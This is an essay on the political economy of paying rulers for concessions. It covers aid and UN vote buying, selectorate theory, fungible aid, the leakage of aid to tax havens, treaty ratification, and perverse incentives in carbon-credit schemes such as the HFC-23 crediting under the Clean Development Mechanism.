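Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2014), in *Geopolitics, Aid and Growth*, found that a given amount of aid does less for growth when donors promise it during a country's time on the Security Council. The difference is larger in autocracies. It also holds within Africa, where governments take turns on the Council more strictly than elsewhere, so winning a seat depends less on a country's circumstances. One possible explanation is that donors approve worse projects or overlook broken conditions when they mainly want a vote.

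This supports the idea that political aid works poorly, but it does not fully support the earlier finding. In their analysis, donors spend most of the money in the four-year period after they promise it, and growth responds in the period after that. On that timetable, much of the aid would arrive too late to cause a slump within four years of a country's election. Quick loans or cash for the budget might affect growth sooner.

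The possibility that Council members already differed from other countries before their election also deserves more weight than it usually gets. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's tests, population was the only reliable predictor of election, and neither prior growth nor prior aid had an effect. But countries whose democracy score had fallen over the previous four years were more likely to win a seat. They traced this to a small group of mostly African cases and attributed it to coincidence, since African countries take turns holding seats. They may be right, but a country that is already becoming more repressive could easily keep doing so after its election, with or without aid.

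Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, studied elections from 1960 to 2022 and found that countries that give more aid are more likely to win. Democracies also had an advantage in most of the analyses. This is further evidence that countries do not win seats at random, although it matters most for rich candidates, which do not receive aid. These doubts affect the finding that aid rises and falls around a country's term less than they affect the growth result, because the aid finding relies on changes in the same country within a few years.

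### Which governments sell votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a vote there is worth much less than one on the Council. But the Assembly votes far more often, and every UN member takes part. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and concluded that American aid bought support. The effect came mainly from grants without conditions and payments directly into a government's budget. They found no comparable effect for aid from the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

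Since the mid-1980s, American law has required the State Department to list the General Assembly votes that matter to the United States, and the aid agency to consider how recipients voted. *Democracy and Multilateralism* (Carter and Stone, 2014) found that democracies sided with the United States on 41 per cent of these votes and other governments on 29 per cent. If small-coalition rulers were the cheapest sellers, we would expect the reverse, with the United States buying most of its votes from autocracies.

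Carter and Stone wanted to know whether democracies agreed with American policy or responded to American pressure. They modelled each vote as a short game in which the recipient votes, anticipating the American response, and the United States then decides whether to reward agreement or punish disagreement. To identify rewards and punishments, they forecast how much aid each country would receive and counted only years in which payments fell well outside the forecast. The analysis covers 136 countries and more than 14,000 votes, with aid data from 1985 to 2001.

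In the model, an otherwise typical democracy has about an 8 per cent chance of being punished after voting against the United States, compared with about 3 per cent for a strict autocracy. The chance of being rewarded after voting with the United States is about 14 per cent for the democracy and 3 per cent for the autocracy. Carter and Stone conclude that democracies are, if anything, more opposed to American positions than autocracies are, but vote with the United States more often because its threats and promises to them are more credible.

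Pakistan had eleven years of democracy and seven years of authoritarian rule in this period. The United States punished it in six of the democratic years and rewarded it in three, but punished or rewarded it only once under authoritarian rule.

Carter and Stone's explanation mostly concerns the buyer, the United States. Aid to dictators is unpopular in Congress, so presidents cannot easily increase it as a reward for a vote. The autocracies that do receive a lot of aid tend to provide something more important, such as a military base or regional stability, and the United States will not risk losing that over a symbolic resolution. After the Trump administration pledged to tie aid more closely to UN votes, the Center for Global Development (2018), a research group in Washington, similarly warned that strict enforcement could damage American interests in areas those votes do not cover.

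This result is compatible with the claim that autocrats are cheap to compensate. A ruler may already be selling access to a military base, and the coding leaves out payments too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in aid, which may be all a cheap seller needs. But if the United States were buying many autocratic votes with such small payments, autocracies should support it more often than they do. At least for symbolic votes, autocracies were not the usual sellers despite their low minimum price, because politics in the United States limited whom it could pay.

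The contrast between regimes may be unreliable. Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, reanalysed Carter and Stone's data. The original method assumes that nothing except a country's measured characteristics links its vote to the American response, which is doubtful when the same two governments deal with each other every year. When Chiou and colleagues allowed for other links, their preliminary results no longer showed that democracies were necessarily more susceptible to American punishment.

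Carter and Stone's game also leaves out aid that a buyer offers in advance to a government that has been voting against it. Chiou and colleagues cite Woo and Chung, who found in 2018 that after the Cold War the United States tended to increase aid to countries whose votes had moved away from its own. If the United States uses both these inducements and rewards for loyal voters, a simple comparison of aid and votes could show very little relationship between them even though it was buying many votes.

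### The trouble with measuring coalition size

All tests of selectorate theory need a measure of the winning coalition's size. The index in *The Logic of Political Survival* draws on the same information as standard ratings of democracy and is closely correlated with them, at about 0.8. This makes it hard to tell whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy, such as free elections or an independent press, explains what governments do.

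The book's tests appeared to show that coalition size mattered after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found an error in the method. When two influences overlap, an ordinary regression estimates each one's effect only from the variation it does not share with the other. The book's tests instead removed from the democracy score everything that coalition size could predict, and used the remainder as the control. This attributed the whole overlap to coalition size, exactly as if the tests had left democracy out.

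Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the full democracy score. Of 70 results for coalition size, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower public spending instead of higher. The earlier results had suggested that moving from the smallest coalitions to the largest added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone estimated was more than four times too high.

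They also report that the index of coalition size and the ratio W/S are almost perfectly correlated (0.99) in the data. In the theory, the two have different roles, since the ratio determines how much supporters fear losing their place. Researchers using this index can therefore hardly test the ratio's effect separately.

In their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They presented new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size, and maintained that coalition size does predict which public and private goods governments provide. This approach seems fair, because a large winning coalition is part of what makes a country democratic, and controlling for a complete democracy score therefore removes some of the effect being tested. But it works only if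 the elements can be separated, and with the old index they overlapped heavily.

The exchange concerned taxes, growth, public services and corruption, so it did not directly overturn the findings about aid. But it gives reason for caution about any claim that coalition size, rather than democracy more broadly, explains who receives aid. Security Council evidence that concerns only the timing of payments does not have this weakness.

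Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a replacement for the old index from detailed ratings of political institutions that the V-Dem research project collects from country experts. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type by testing how well each accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. This is a better test than the old index received, but it is partly circular because it favours whichever indicator best tracks public and private goods, and the theory already assumes that coalition size determines these. An indicator could do well without correctly identifying the people on whom a particular ruler depends.

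A V-Dem policy brief describes a 2025 paper in which Knutsen and colleagues argue that a regime's survival depends on the diversity of the groups that support it, as well as on their number. Knowing who a ruler's supporters are may be more useful for pricing a concession than a better estimate of coalition size (W), because the price depends so much on which supporters the concession would hurt.

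## What to pay with

A ruler who needs $5 million to keep 1,000 supporters loyal could receive it as a bank transfer, a loan, a road, a shipload of wheat, a team of engineers or access to a satellite network. The ruler won't value these equally, even if they cost the buyer the same. Some are easier to pass on to supporters, some are easier for the buyer to stop if the ruler cheats, and some do more damage to the ruler's people.

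| Form of payment | Can the ruler pass it to supporters? | Can the buyer stop it? | Main danger to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | very easily | future instalments only | pays for patronage and repression |
| Loans | very easily | future instalments only | the same, plus debt for later taxpayers |
| Projects | through contracts and the choice of site | until the work is finished | waste, and neglect of unfavoured regions |
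| Goods | by selling or rationing them | future shipments only | slight for wheat, serious for weapons |
| Technology and expertise | partly, through firms and ministries | not once people have learned it | depends on what it can do |
| Access to a service | partly, through licences | at any time | sudden loss for people who rely on it |

Access to a service is the easiest form of side payment to stop, which is one reason it appeals to people who design AI agreements. But supporters can't save it as they can money. If everyone in the country can use the service, it is a public good and does little for a small-coalition ruler. The ruler would have to ration access, for instance by licensing the service only to friendly companies.

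A loan gives the ruler the same money as a grant but leaves later taxpayers to repay it, most of whom will never belong to the winning coalition. *Why Give Aid to Resource-Rich Autocrats?* (Sarr, Ravetti and Swanson, 2015) finds that loans, unlike grants, are more likely to go to autocracies rich in natural resources. It suggests that lenders want a claim on the resources if the borrower can't repay, though its evidence about motives is indirect.

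They also warn that an insecure ruler who suddenly has a lot of cash may loot it and leave, so the buyer has to start again with a successor. In their data, most kinds of aid were associated with more political instability in resource-rich autocracies, but humanitarian aid was not. Two of their examples of looting, Mobutu in Zaire and Suharto in Indonesia, each ruled for over thirty years, so the temptation to leave early can't always be strong.

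Stopping a payment can do harm too. Ahmed, Schwab and Werker found in *The political transfer problem* that falls in aid made civil war more common in Muslim countries. A buyer who knows this may hesitate to cut off a ruler who cheats, and the ruler may count on that hesitation.

Votes in the UN General Assembly give some idea of which forms of payment governments value. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* linked votes to budget support and untied grants but found no detectable effect from American loans. Project aid seemed to matter at first, but the link weakened once the analysis allowed for votes attracting aid. That correction used aid from donors such as Norway and Sweden to predict American aid, and the paper's own test showed that it was a poor predictor. A second method also favoured budget support, so the ranking is plausible but not firm.

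The recipient of an untied grant may spend it on goods from any country. The same paper cites an estimate that tying aid to the donor's own exporters lowers its value by 13 to 23 per cent. A ruler who would accept $5 million in untied aid would then need about $5.7 million to $6.5 million in tied aid.

### Money that the ruler can redirect

Aid is fungible if a government can spend it as it likes, or if it pays for something the government would have bought anyway. Suppose a government has set aside $10 million for a hospital and a donor offers to build it. The government can now spend its $10 million on something else, such as bonuses for its generals, even if the donor can show that all the aid went into the hospital. Aid for a hospital that the government would never have built is non-fungible, because it frees no money.

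The same project can therefore be fungible in one country but not in another. A government that does nothing for its people may have the least opportunity to divert aid this way, since it has no health budget for the donor to replace.

Bermeo (2015), in *Aid Is Not Oil*, builds the distinction into a model of aid-for-policy deals. A democratic buyer wants a concession from an autocratic government and can pay with any mixture of fungible aid, F, and non-fungible aid, N. With the notation slightly simplified, the buyer's benefit from a deal is

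ω + S(R − F − N) − βF

Here ω is the value of the concession, R is the buyer's budget, and S measures the benefit of whatever the buyer does with the money it has left. The last term is the new one. Fungible aid helps an autocratic government resist democratic change, and β is how much the buyer minds this for each unit of fungible aid. The autocratic government's benefit is

s(r + F) + V(N) − C

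Fungible aid adds to the government's own revenue, r, and s is the benefit of spending the total. V is how much the government values programmes it would not have funded itself, and C is what it loses by making the concession. Without a deal, the buyer gets S(R) and the recipient gets s(r), and each accepts only a deal that leaves it at least as well off.

Bermeo assumes that the recipient generally prefers fungible aid, so a given favour costs less when the buyer pays in that form. Suppose the ruler would accept either $5 million in cash or $7.5 million in programmes. If the buyer thinks each dollar of cash does 20 cents' worth of harm to the prospects for democracy, the cash costs $6 million in total and is still the better choice. If each dollar does a dollar's worth of harm, the total is $10 million, and the buyer should pay for programmes instead. The two options cost the same when the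 harm is 50 cents per dollar of cash.

Programmes become a worse way to pay as the payment grows. A government may welcome one new port, but it has much less use for a fourth, while it can always use more cash. The buyer may therefore do best to start with programmes and switch to cash when another programme would be worth too little to the government. However, a government may value technical help more than cash if nobody in the country has the expertise, and Bermeo says that the buyer should supply such help first.

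The model also predicts who will get cash. When the Cold War ended, most poor countries had less to sell to Western governments, and those governments began to care more about democracy. Both changes should have reduced fungible aid, because recipients that needed a lot of it became too expensive and the rest got more of their payment in programmes. But a government that can still offer something very valuable, and would give up a lot by doing so, needs a large payment, and a large payment will contain more cash.

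### Whether aid keeps autocrats in power

Bermeo tested these predictions on 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010. She looked for rises of at least three points in one year on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. These occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of country-years, both during and after the Cold War. She then asked whether they were rarer in countries to which democratic donors had promised more aid per head two years earlier.

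The link existed during the Cold War but disappeared afterward, and the difference between the two periods is unlikely to be due to chance. Bermeo found the same pattern when she compared each country only with itself at other times, and when she used a different measure of democracy.

The exception was the countries most important to the United States, which Bermeo identified as the five largest recipients of American military aid each year. In those countries, more development aid was still associated with less democratic change after the Cold War. The result was similar for the ten largest recipients.

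Nobody can directly observe how fungible aid is, so Bermeo compared it with oil revenue, which a government can spend on anything. Oil wealth was associated with less democratic change after the Cold War, and its effect did not depend on a country's importance to the United States. If aid were just another source of free money, its effect should have followed the same pattern. The comparison is good evidence that aid differs from oil, but it doesn't prove that fungibility is the reason. Donors might have kept giving cash after 1991 but become more willing to stop when a ruler cancelled an election, whereas oil buyers seldom stop buying for that reason.

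These results challenged three earlier studies. Morrison argued that aid, oil revenue and borrowing all stabilise regimes in the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued in 2010 that aid and oil both help small-coalition rulers survive threats of revolution. In *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), Ahmed studied 97 countries from 1975 to 2004 and concluded that aid and migrants' remittances pay for patronage in autocracies, making governments less likely to fall. Bermeo obtained the data behind all three studies and found problems in each.

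Morrison's measure of aid included large grants to rich countries and left out aid in kind. When Bermeo split the data by period, grants were associated with regime stability only before 1989. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results, oil and total non-tax revenue had clear effects on leaders' survival, but the estimate for aid alone was small and statistically insignificant. Ahmed's scale of autocracy treated one step at the autocratic end as more than 200 times as large as one step at the democratic end. After switching to a scale with equal steps and making several other corrections, Bermeo found no significant evidence that aid prolonged autocratic governments in any period.

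The earlier studies' account of how free money helps a ruler is still sound, and Bermeo's own results support it for the Cold War and for important recipients. Her main test counts moves towards democracy, whereas two of the earlier studies, one by Ahmed and one by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, looked at how long governments and leaders last. One autocrat can replace another without any move towards democracy, so aid could keep a particular ruler in office without showing up in her main test. Her reanalysis shows that the evidence for this effect was weak, but it doesn't rule the effect out. *Foreign Aid and Autocratic Survival*, a review of existing research, concludes that aid tends to stabilise the existing regime, whatever its type.

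Bermeo's exception probably matters more than her average result to someone designing a side payment. A government whose restraint is worth a large payment is almost by definition strategically important to the buyer, so the buyer will want agreement quickly and have little power to dictate how the ruler spends the money.

The average may also have changed since 2010. V-Dem describes obstacles to promoting democracy abroad and a sudden reversal by the United States. The Loop's *How international aid inadvertently props up autocratic regimes* reports that rich countries are cutting aid and tying the rest more openly to their own strategic interests, so autocracies such as Egypt may get more money with fewer safeguards. In Bermeo's terms, β has fallen, and buyers should be returning to cash. Who the buyer is also matters. Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil*, a Brookings summary of her research, reports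 that between 1992 and 2007 aid from authoritarian donors was associated with less democratisation and aid from democratic donors with more.

### Where the payments end up

If rulers pass aid on to their supporters, some of it should turn up in the supporters' bank accounts. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) looks for it in confidential records of deposits in foreign banks. The paper covers deposits held by residents of the 22 countries most dependent on World Bank aid, quarter by quarter, from 1990 to 2010.

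When a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its national income, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands rose by about 3.4 per cent in the same quarter. Deposits in countries without strong bank secrecy, such as Germany and France, did not rise. Haven deposits averaged about 2.2 per cent of national income, so the increase came to roughly 7.5 cents for each dollar of aid.

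The timing makes other explanations harder to believe. Deposits did not rise in the quarters before the money arrived, and the increase did not reverse afterwards. Excluding wars, coups, natural disasters and financial crises made little difference. But the records don't include the account holders' names, and some could be honest contractors moving their fees abroad. Andersen and colleagues doubt this because the increases were, if anything, larger where foreign firms had won more of the contracts.

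The rate of leakage depended heavily on which countries they included. Among the seven most aid-dependent countries it was around 15 per cent. In a wider group of 46 it was about 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. Andersen and colleagues had earlier estimated that 15 per cent of oil income in badly governed countries went to havens, and they suggest that donors' monitoring keeps the figure for aid lower. All these estimates leave out villas, cars and money hidden behind shell companies. They also leave out anything that supporters received and kept at home, so they don't measure how much of the aid reached the winning coalition.

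Aid for specific investment projects was associated with larger rises in haven deposits than aid for general policy programmes was. The difference may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that projects are harder to steal from. A contractor can, for example, overcharge for a dam and share the profit with a minister.

A ruler can also reward supporters by choosing where a project goes. *Trading Favors?* (2022), a summary from the Stockholm research centre Misum, describes a study of World Bank projects in 2,043 regions of 134 countries. In ordinary years, regions dominated by the leader's ethnic group got slightly fewer projects than others, but they got more projects and larger sums than usual while their country sat on the UN Security Council. The leader's birthplace got no such advantage. The effect came mainly from the part of the Bank that charges interest on its loans. Member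 governments have more influence over decisions there than in the part that follows fixed rules to help the poorest countries.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bank deposits. An earlier draft of the same study, *Trading Favors?* (Perotta Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård 2020), found no consistent change in favouritism during Council terms. *International Politics and the Subnational Allocation of World Bank Development Projects* (DiLorenzo 2023) also found little sign of such a change.

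Perotta Berlin and colleagues cite other findings that suggest lenders sometimes relax their rules as a side payment. The International Monetary Fund attached fewer conditions to its loans for Council members, and the World Bank accepted weaker projects from them. Rulers value discretion over how to spend a loan, and granting it costs the lender nothing up front.

### What safeguards do to the price

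Most people would regard these leaks as a failure of aid. In selectorate theory, they are how a side payment works.

Safeguards therefore raise the price. If audits and earmarking let supporters capture only a quarter of each dollar, the ruler who needed $5 million now needs $20 million. If supporters gained only the 7.5 per cent that leaked into haven accounts, the figure would be about $67 million. If perfect safeguards left supporters with nothing they valued, no sum would be enough. Whenever a deal is possible, supporters end up with the same $5 million. The safeguards change what the buyer gets for the rest of the money, which might be good clinics or a half-finished dam.

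In Bermeo's model, a government may value a clinic that it wouldn't have built itself. Selectorate theory gives less reason to expect this, because it assumes that a ruler cares only about staying in office and so will value the clinic only for the supporters it pleases.

But according to the theory, a buyer who pays exactly the minimum price makes the ruler no safer than with no deal. The harm comes from paying more than the minimum in a form the ruler can use. In the earlier example, the two leaders could settle anywhere between $5 million and $2 billion, so the payment could be far above the minimum.

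It would make sense to pay the minimum the ruler would accept in cash and to insist that anything above it go to programmes the government would not have funded. If the two sides settle on $100 million, the buyer could transfer $5 million and spend $95 million on clinics run by independent organisations. The ruler would still be willing to accept, because the cash alone covers the supporters' loss. But a ruler in a strong bargaining position will hold out for more cash, and the buyer never knows the exact minimum. A buyer who guesses too low loses the agreement, so we should expect the cash share to rise in important negotiations.

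Donors already use such methods. Bermeo cites Dietrich's finding that donors tend to bypass the government in badly governed countries. She also quotes Hilary Benn, a former British development minister, who described paying for education in Kenya through a separate bank account because giving the money to the government was too risky. A separate account stops officials from taking the money directly, but the government can still cut its own school budget by the same amount. The buyer therefore also has to know what the government would have spent.

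### The moral objection to paying

Even a cheap and effective payment may be morally wrong. It gives money to people who hold power by force and may reward them for giving up something they should never have had. Mobutu's government received hundreds of millions of dollars a year in aid in return for supporting the fight against communists in Angola. Sarr and colleagues report that Mobutu embezzled almost half of the $12 billion that donors and lenders gave Zaire during his rule. The donors had good reason to know what kind of government they were paying, and the people of Zaire lived with the result.

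The usual answer is that the agreement may be worth it. Refusing to pay does not remove the ruler, and it may leave the world exposed to a danger that a modest sum would reduce. If a country's restraint is worth $80 billion to the rest of the world, as in the example at the beginning, it seems perverse to reject it because $5 million would go to a thousand unpleasant people. This answer is much weaker when the payment buys a vote for a Security Council resolution that would have passed anyway.

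It also adds benefits and harms into a single total, although they fall on different people. Foreigners get most of the safety, while the ruler's subjects, who had no say in the bargain, bear the risk of more years of bad government. A buyer who relies on the size of the total gain should be willing to spend some of it on those subjects, through aid that bypasses the government and doesn't depend on whether the ruler keeps the agreement. With $80 billion at stake, the buyers could spend a hundred times the ruler's price on the country's health and schools and still have a large net gain.

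Some forms of payment remain objectionable even then. A buyer who pays with riot equipment or a surveillance system directly supplies the means of repression. A ruler might value these more than anything else of the same cost, which would make them the cheapest way to buy agreement. But if the stakes justify paying such a ruler at all, they usually justify paying somewhat more in another form.

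## What to pay for

Besides the price and form of payment, a buyer must decide what the ruler has to do to earn it. The buyer can pay the ruler to sign an agreement, to carry out a visible act such as dismantling a factory, or to keep a danger low for many years. Buyers usually want the lasting result, but it is the hardest to check, so they often pay for a signature or an act and hope the result follows.

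| What earns the payment | How the buyer checks | How the ruler can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A signature | looks at the list of members | signs and carries on as before |
| An observable act | sends inspectors or watches from outside | does what was already planned, or moves the activity elsewhere |
| A lasting result | compares the outcome with a baseline | enlarges the danger before the deal, or hides what is left of it |

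The baseline is what the ruler would have done without the payment. Nobody can observe it, so the two sides have to agree on an estimate, and a ruler can profit from a bad estimate without lying.

### Signing and carrying on

The UN Convention Against Torture, in force since 1987, requires governments to outlaw torture and take steps to prevent it. Dictatorships that torture are more likely to ratify it than dictatorships that don't, as Vreeland (2008) showed in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* with records from 1985 to 1996. Democracies follow roughly the opposite pattern. By one of his two measures, dictatorships that did not practise torture never ratified the convention, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

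Joining the convention placed little burden on dictatorships. Its committee of experts can hear complaints from other governments or from individuals only if the accused country has separately agreed to this. Of the 122 dictatorships in Vreeland's records, 38 ratified the convention and only five accepted both kinds of complaint.

Vreeland argues that torture and ratification have a common cause in a dictator's tolerance of several parties. In a one-party state, people know that opposition brings punishment, so few try it and the police have less occasion to torture. Where a dictator tolerates several parties, nobody is sure how much dissent is allowed. Some people go too far and the police torture them. The legal parties also press for concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one to grant. Chile fits this account. General Pinochet legalised parties in 1987, signed the convention the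 same year and ratified it the next.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that signing is a threat to the opposition. The convention makes it more likely that a torturer who loses power will face trial, so dictators who sign it and keep torturing show the opposition that they are willing to do whatever it takes to stay in office. Hollyer and Rosendorff predict that dictators who sign will last longer and face less opposition, and they report evidence for both. But the same would be true of a dictator who had won over the legal parties with a concession, so this evidence does not clearly favour their account over Vreeland's.

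In both accounts, the audience for ratification is domestic. Many scholars had assumed instead that governments ratify human rights treaties to please foreign donors. *Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons 2015) tested this by looking for extra aid, new trade and investment agreements, and public praise after countries accepted any of four human rights commitments, including the torture convention, and found almost none. Donors who care about torture can look at what a government does. When the US Congress barred economic aid to severe violators in 1975, for example, it commissioned reports on each recipient's conduct rather than relying on treaty membership.

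Paying these rulers to sign the Convention against Torture would have wasted money, since many were signing anyway for reasons unrelated to stopping torture. Paying them to accept outside complaints would have made more sense, because few did so without payment. Still, a ruler who signs without meaning to comply can face consequences later. A decade after Pinochet ratified the convention, British and Spanish courts relied on its extradition rules to hold him.

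### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

Sometimes ratification alone is worth paying for. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only once it was ratified by enough of them to account for 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had refused to join, so the treaty could not reach that threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent.

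In May 2004 the European Union concluded talks with Russia and agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. President Putin said the EU's flexibility in those talks was bound to help the Kyoto Protocol's prospects in Russia. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005. The trade deal also contained Russian concessions on matters such as market access, so nobody can tell how much of the EU's support was payment for Kyoto.

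Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol required almost no restraint. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them about a third below that. When the first round of targets ended in 2012, a few months after Russia joined the World Trade Organization, it declined to accept a target for the second round.

The bargain failed to buy Russian emission cuts, but Russia's ratification brought into force a treaty that bound the EU's other partners. A signature is worth paying for when it changes what other countries have to do, and the buyer can get the full benefit on the day the treaty takes effect. In most agreements, though, one more member that doesn't change its own behavior adds very little.

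### Paying for progress

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, launched in 2002, requires its members to do more than sign up. Governments publish what they receive from oil, gas and mining companies, the companies publish what they pay, and an independent reconciler compares the figures. By late 2013, 20 of the 23 countries that fully met the standard scored 40 or less out of 100 on a well-known index of perceived corruption, where 100 is very clean, even though corrupt officials would seem to have good reason to stay away.

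*The Transparency Paradox* (David-Barrett and Okamura, 2013) suggests that governments join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative partly to attract aid. A country first announces that it intends to join. It becomes a candidate after meeting five requirements, including setting up a group of officials, companies and campaigners to oversee the work, and is declared compliant after meeting fifteen more. David-Barrett and Okamura found no rise in aid after the announcement, but aid rose around a country's first published report and its candidacy, and rose most around full compliance.

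The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Taken literally, the estimate for compliance would mean that aid increased more than a hundredfold. The method probably gives a lot of weight to countries that went from no recorded aid to some, and only a handful of countries in the analysis had become compliant. Donors may also have been rewarding better government in general. Even so, we would expect this pattern if donors paid for difficult steps but not for an easy promise.

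Corruption also seemed to fall. David-Barrett and Okamura paired each member country with a similar one nearby that had not joined, and compared their scores on the corruption index, which then ran from 0 to 10. From two years before candidacy to two years after, members' scores improved by about 0.24 points relative to their pairs' scores. The improvement is small, and the index measures perceptions, which might improve simply because a government has joined a respected group. David-Barrett and Okamura say they cannot show that membership caused the change.

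They do describe a plausible way it could. The oversight group gave campaigners access to officials and figures for the first time. In Nigeria the process led to ten years of retrospective audits, which found $2.6 billion in revenue unaccounted for. A government that had joined for the money could not easily control how campaigners used their new access.

Countries that were both very corrupt and very rich in resources were less likely to join the initiative, and Angola, the original target of the campaign behind it, had shown no interest. This fits the argument about the minimum price. Where oil money keeps the winning coalition loyal, publishing the accounts threatens that arrangement, and the aid on offer is far too small to compensate.

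### The baseline problem

Suppose a buyer offers a ruler $1 million for every missile scrapped. If a missile costs $400,000 to build, the ruler can make $600,000 by building one in order to scrap it. The buyer's inspectors will correctly confirm that the ruler has destroyed a missile. If the buyer instead pays a yearly sum for work on reducing the stockpile, the ruler can keep collecting it by never finishing the work.

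The Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, created almost exactly the first of these incentives. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. A factory in a developing country could burn this gas and receive one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and the market's rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The factory could then sell the credits to rich countries, which used them to meet their own targets.

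A 2011 paper by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities*, puts the cost of burning the gas at $0.20 to $0.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. In its example, a credit sells for $16, about 30 times the higher figure.

A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 refrigerant a year, and 3 tonnes of waste HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, has 300 tonnes of HFC-23 to burn. This is equivalent to 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning it costs about $1.8 million, at $0.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and earns $56 million in credits. The credits are worth about $5,600 per tonne of refrigerant, more than the $1,000 to $4,000 sale price assumed in the UN paper, so the factory earns more from its waste than from its refrigerant. Halving the waste rate would cost the company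 about $27 million a year.

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this. They admitted only existing factories and used each factory's records to set two limits on its credits. The credits covered no more refrigerant than the factory had made in its highest-output recent year up to 2004. They also covered a waste rate no higher than the factory's lowest in the last three years of that period, and never above 3 per cent. A factory therefore earned nothing by raising its waste rate above that limit, but it still lost money by going below it.

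### How the factories responded

Nineteen factories joined the scheme, eleven of them in China. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analysed the monitoring reports of the 17 that had received credits by early 2010. Waste rates had varied a good deal from year to year before the scheme, but once they had joined, most factories kept theirs at or just above the highest rate that earned credits.

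Two factories, Changshu Haike in China and Quimobásicos in Mexico, provided a better test. Each had a period when it could earn no credits because it had already made its full yearly allowance of refrigerant. Both ran at much lower waste rates during that period, and one got down to 1.1 per cent. Another factory cut back or stopped production whenever it reached its yearly allowance and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. Two short periods are not much data, but it is hard to think of another reason why the same equipment would produce less waste when waste no longer earned credits.

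Russian factories had even more freedom. They earned credits through Joint Implementation, a separate Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries, in which the host government could approve its own country's projects. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) attributes 54 million credits to four Russian projects that burned waste gases. Three of the projects dropped their limits on waste, and the fourth never had any.

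The researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste then rose to unprecedented levels without a matching rise in useful output. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* gives the example of a factory in Perm that makes sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. Its waste rose from 2 per cent of its useful output before it could earn credits to 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Schneider estimates that the Russian factories received 28 to 33 million credits too many, more than half of their total.

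The factories burned the extra gas, so it did not warm the planet directly. The damage came from buyers using the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. The Russian government had no reason to object because its Kyoto target was so loose that it could give away credits for reductions that never happened and still meet the target.

### Why the buyer keeps paying

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) uses a simple game to show that the problem can persist even with perfect information, so bad estimates of the baseline are not the only cause. A company decides whether to build a factory that would be worth building only with income from credits. If it builds, the scheme's board decides whether to issue them. By then, the board can either pay the company to burn the gas or let the gas escape, and it pays because that does less harm. The company can predict this, so it builds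 the factory even if the board has announced in advance that it will refuse. Calel finds that repeating the game does not help, because the board gains nothing by refusing if the company always builds.

A ruler considering starting a weapons programme in order to be paid to give it up is in the same position as the company, and North Korea's repeated bargains raise the suspicion that it has used this strategy.

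The board did hold firm on the baseline and refuse new factories, so refusal is possible, but it left some of the cheapest emission cuts in the world undone. The UN paper cites evidence that new factories released a substantial amount of HFC-23 in 2007 and 2008, when burning it would have cost a few percent of what the scheme was paying elsewhere.

### How the rules changed

The board suspended the method in 2010, which stopped new projects and prevented existing ones from renewing. CDM Watch (2011) describes a proposal to lower the ceiling on the waste rate from 3 per cent to either 1 or 1.4 per cent. In its 2010 submission, Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2 per cent, far below what any factory had achieved. The table applies these ceilings to the factory in the example, which still has to burn all 300 tonnes at a cost of about $1.8 million.

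| Highest waste rate that earns credits | HFC-23 that earns credits | Income at $16 a credit | Income compared with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 tonnes | $56.2 million | 32 times |
| 1% | 100 tonnes | $18.7 million | 11 times |
| 0.2% | 20 tonnes | $3.7 million | 2 times |

In November 2011 the board cut the credits by two-thirds, in line with the middle row. A factory that could reach 1 per cent no longer had a reason to produce more waste than that, but it still had a strong reason to keep making refrigerant, whether or not anyone wanted it. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) criticised this. The change also did not apply to factories' current crediting periods. The buyers did more to end the trade. The EU stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market after April 2013, and New Zealand banned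 them too.

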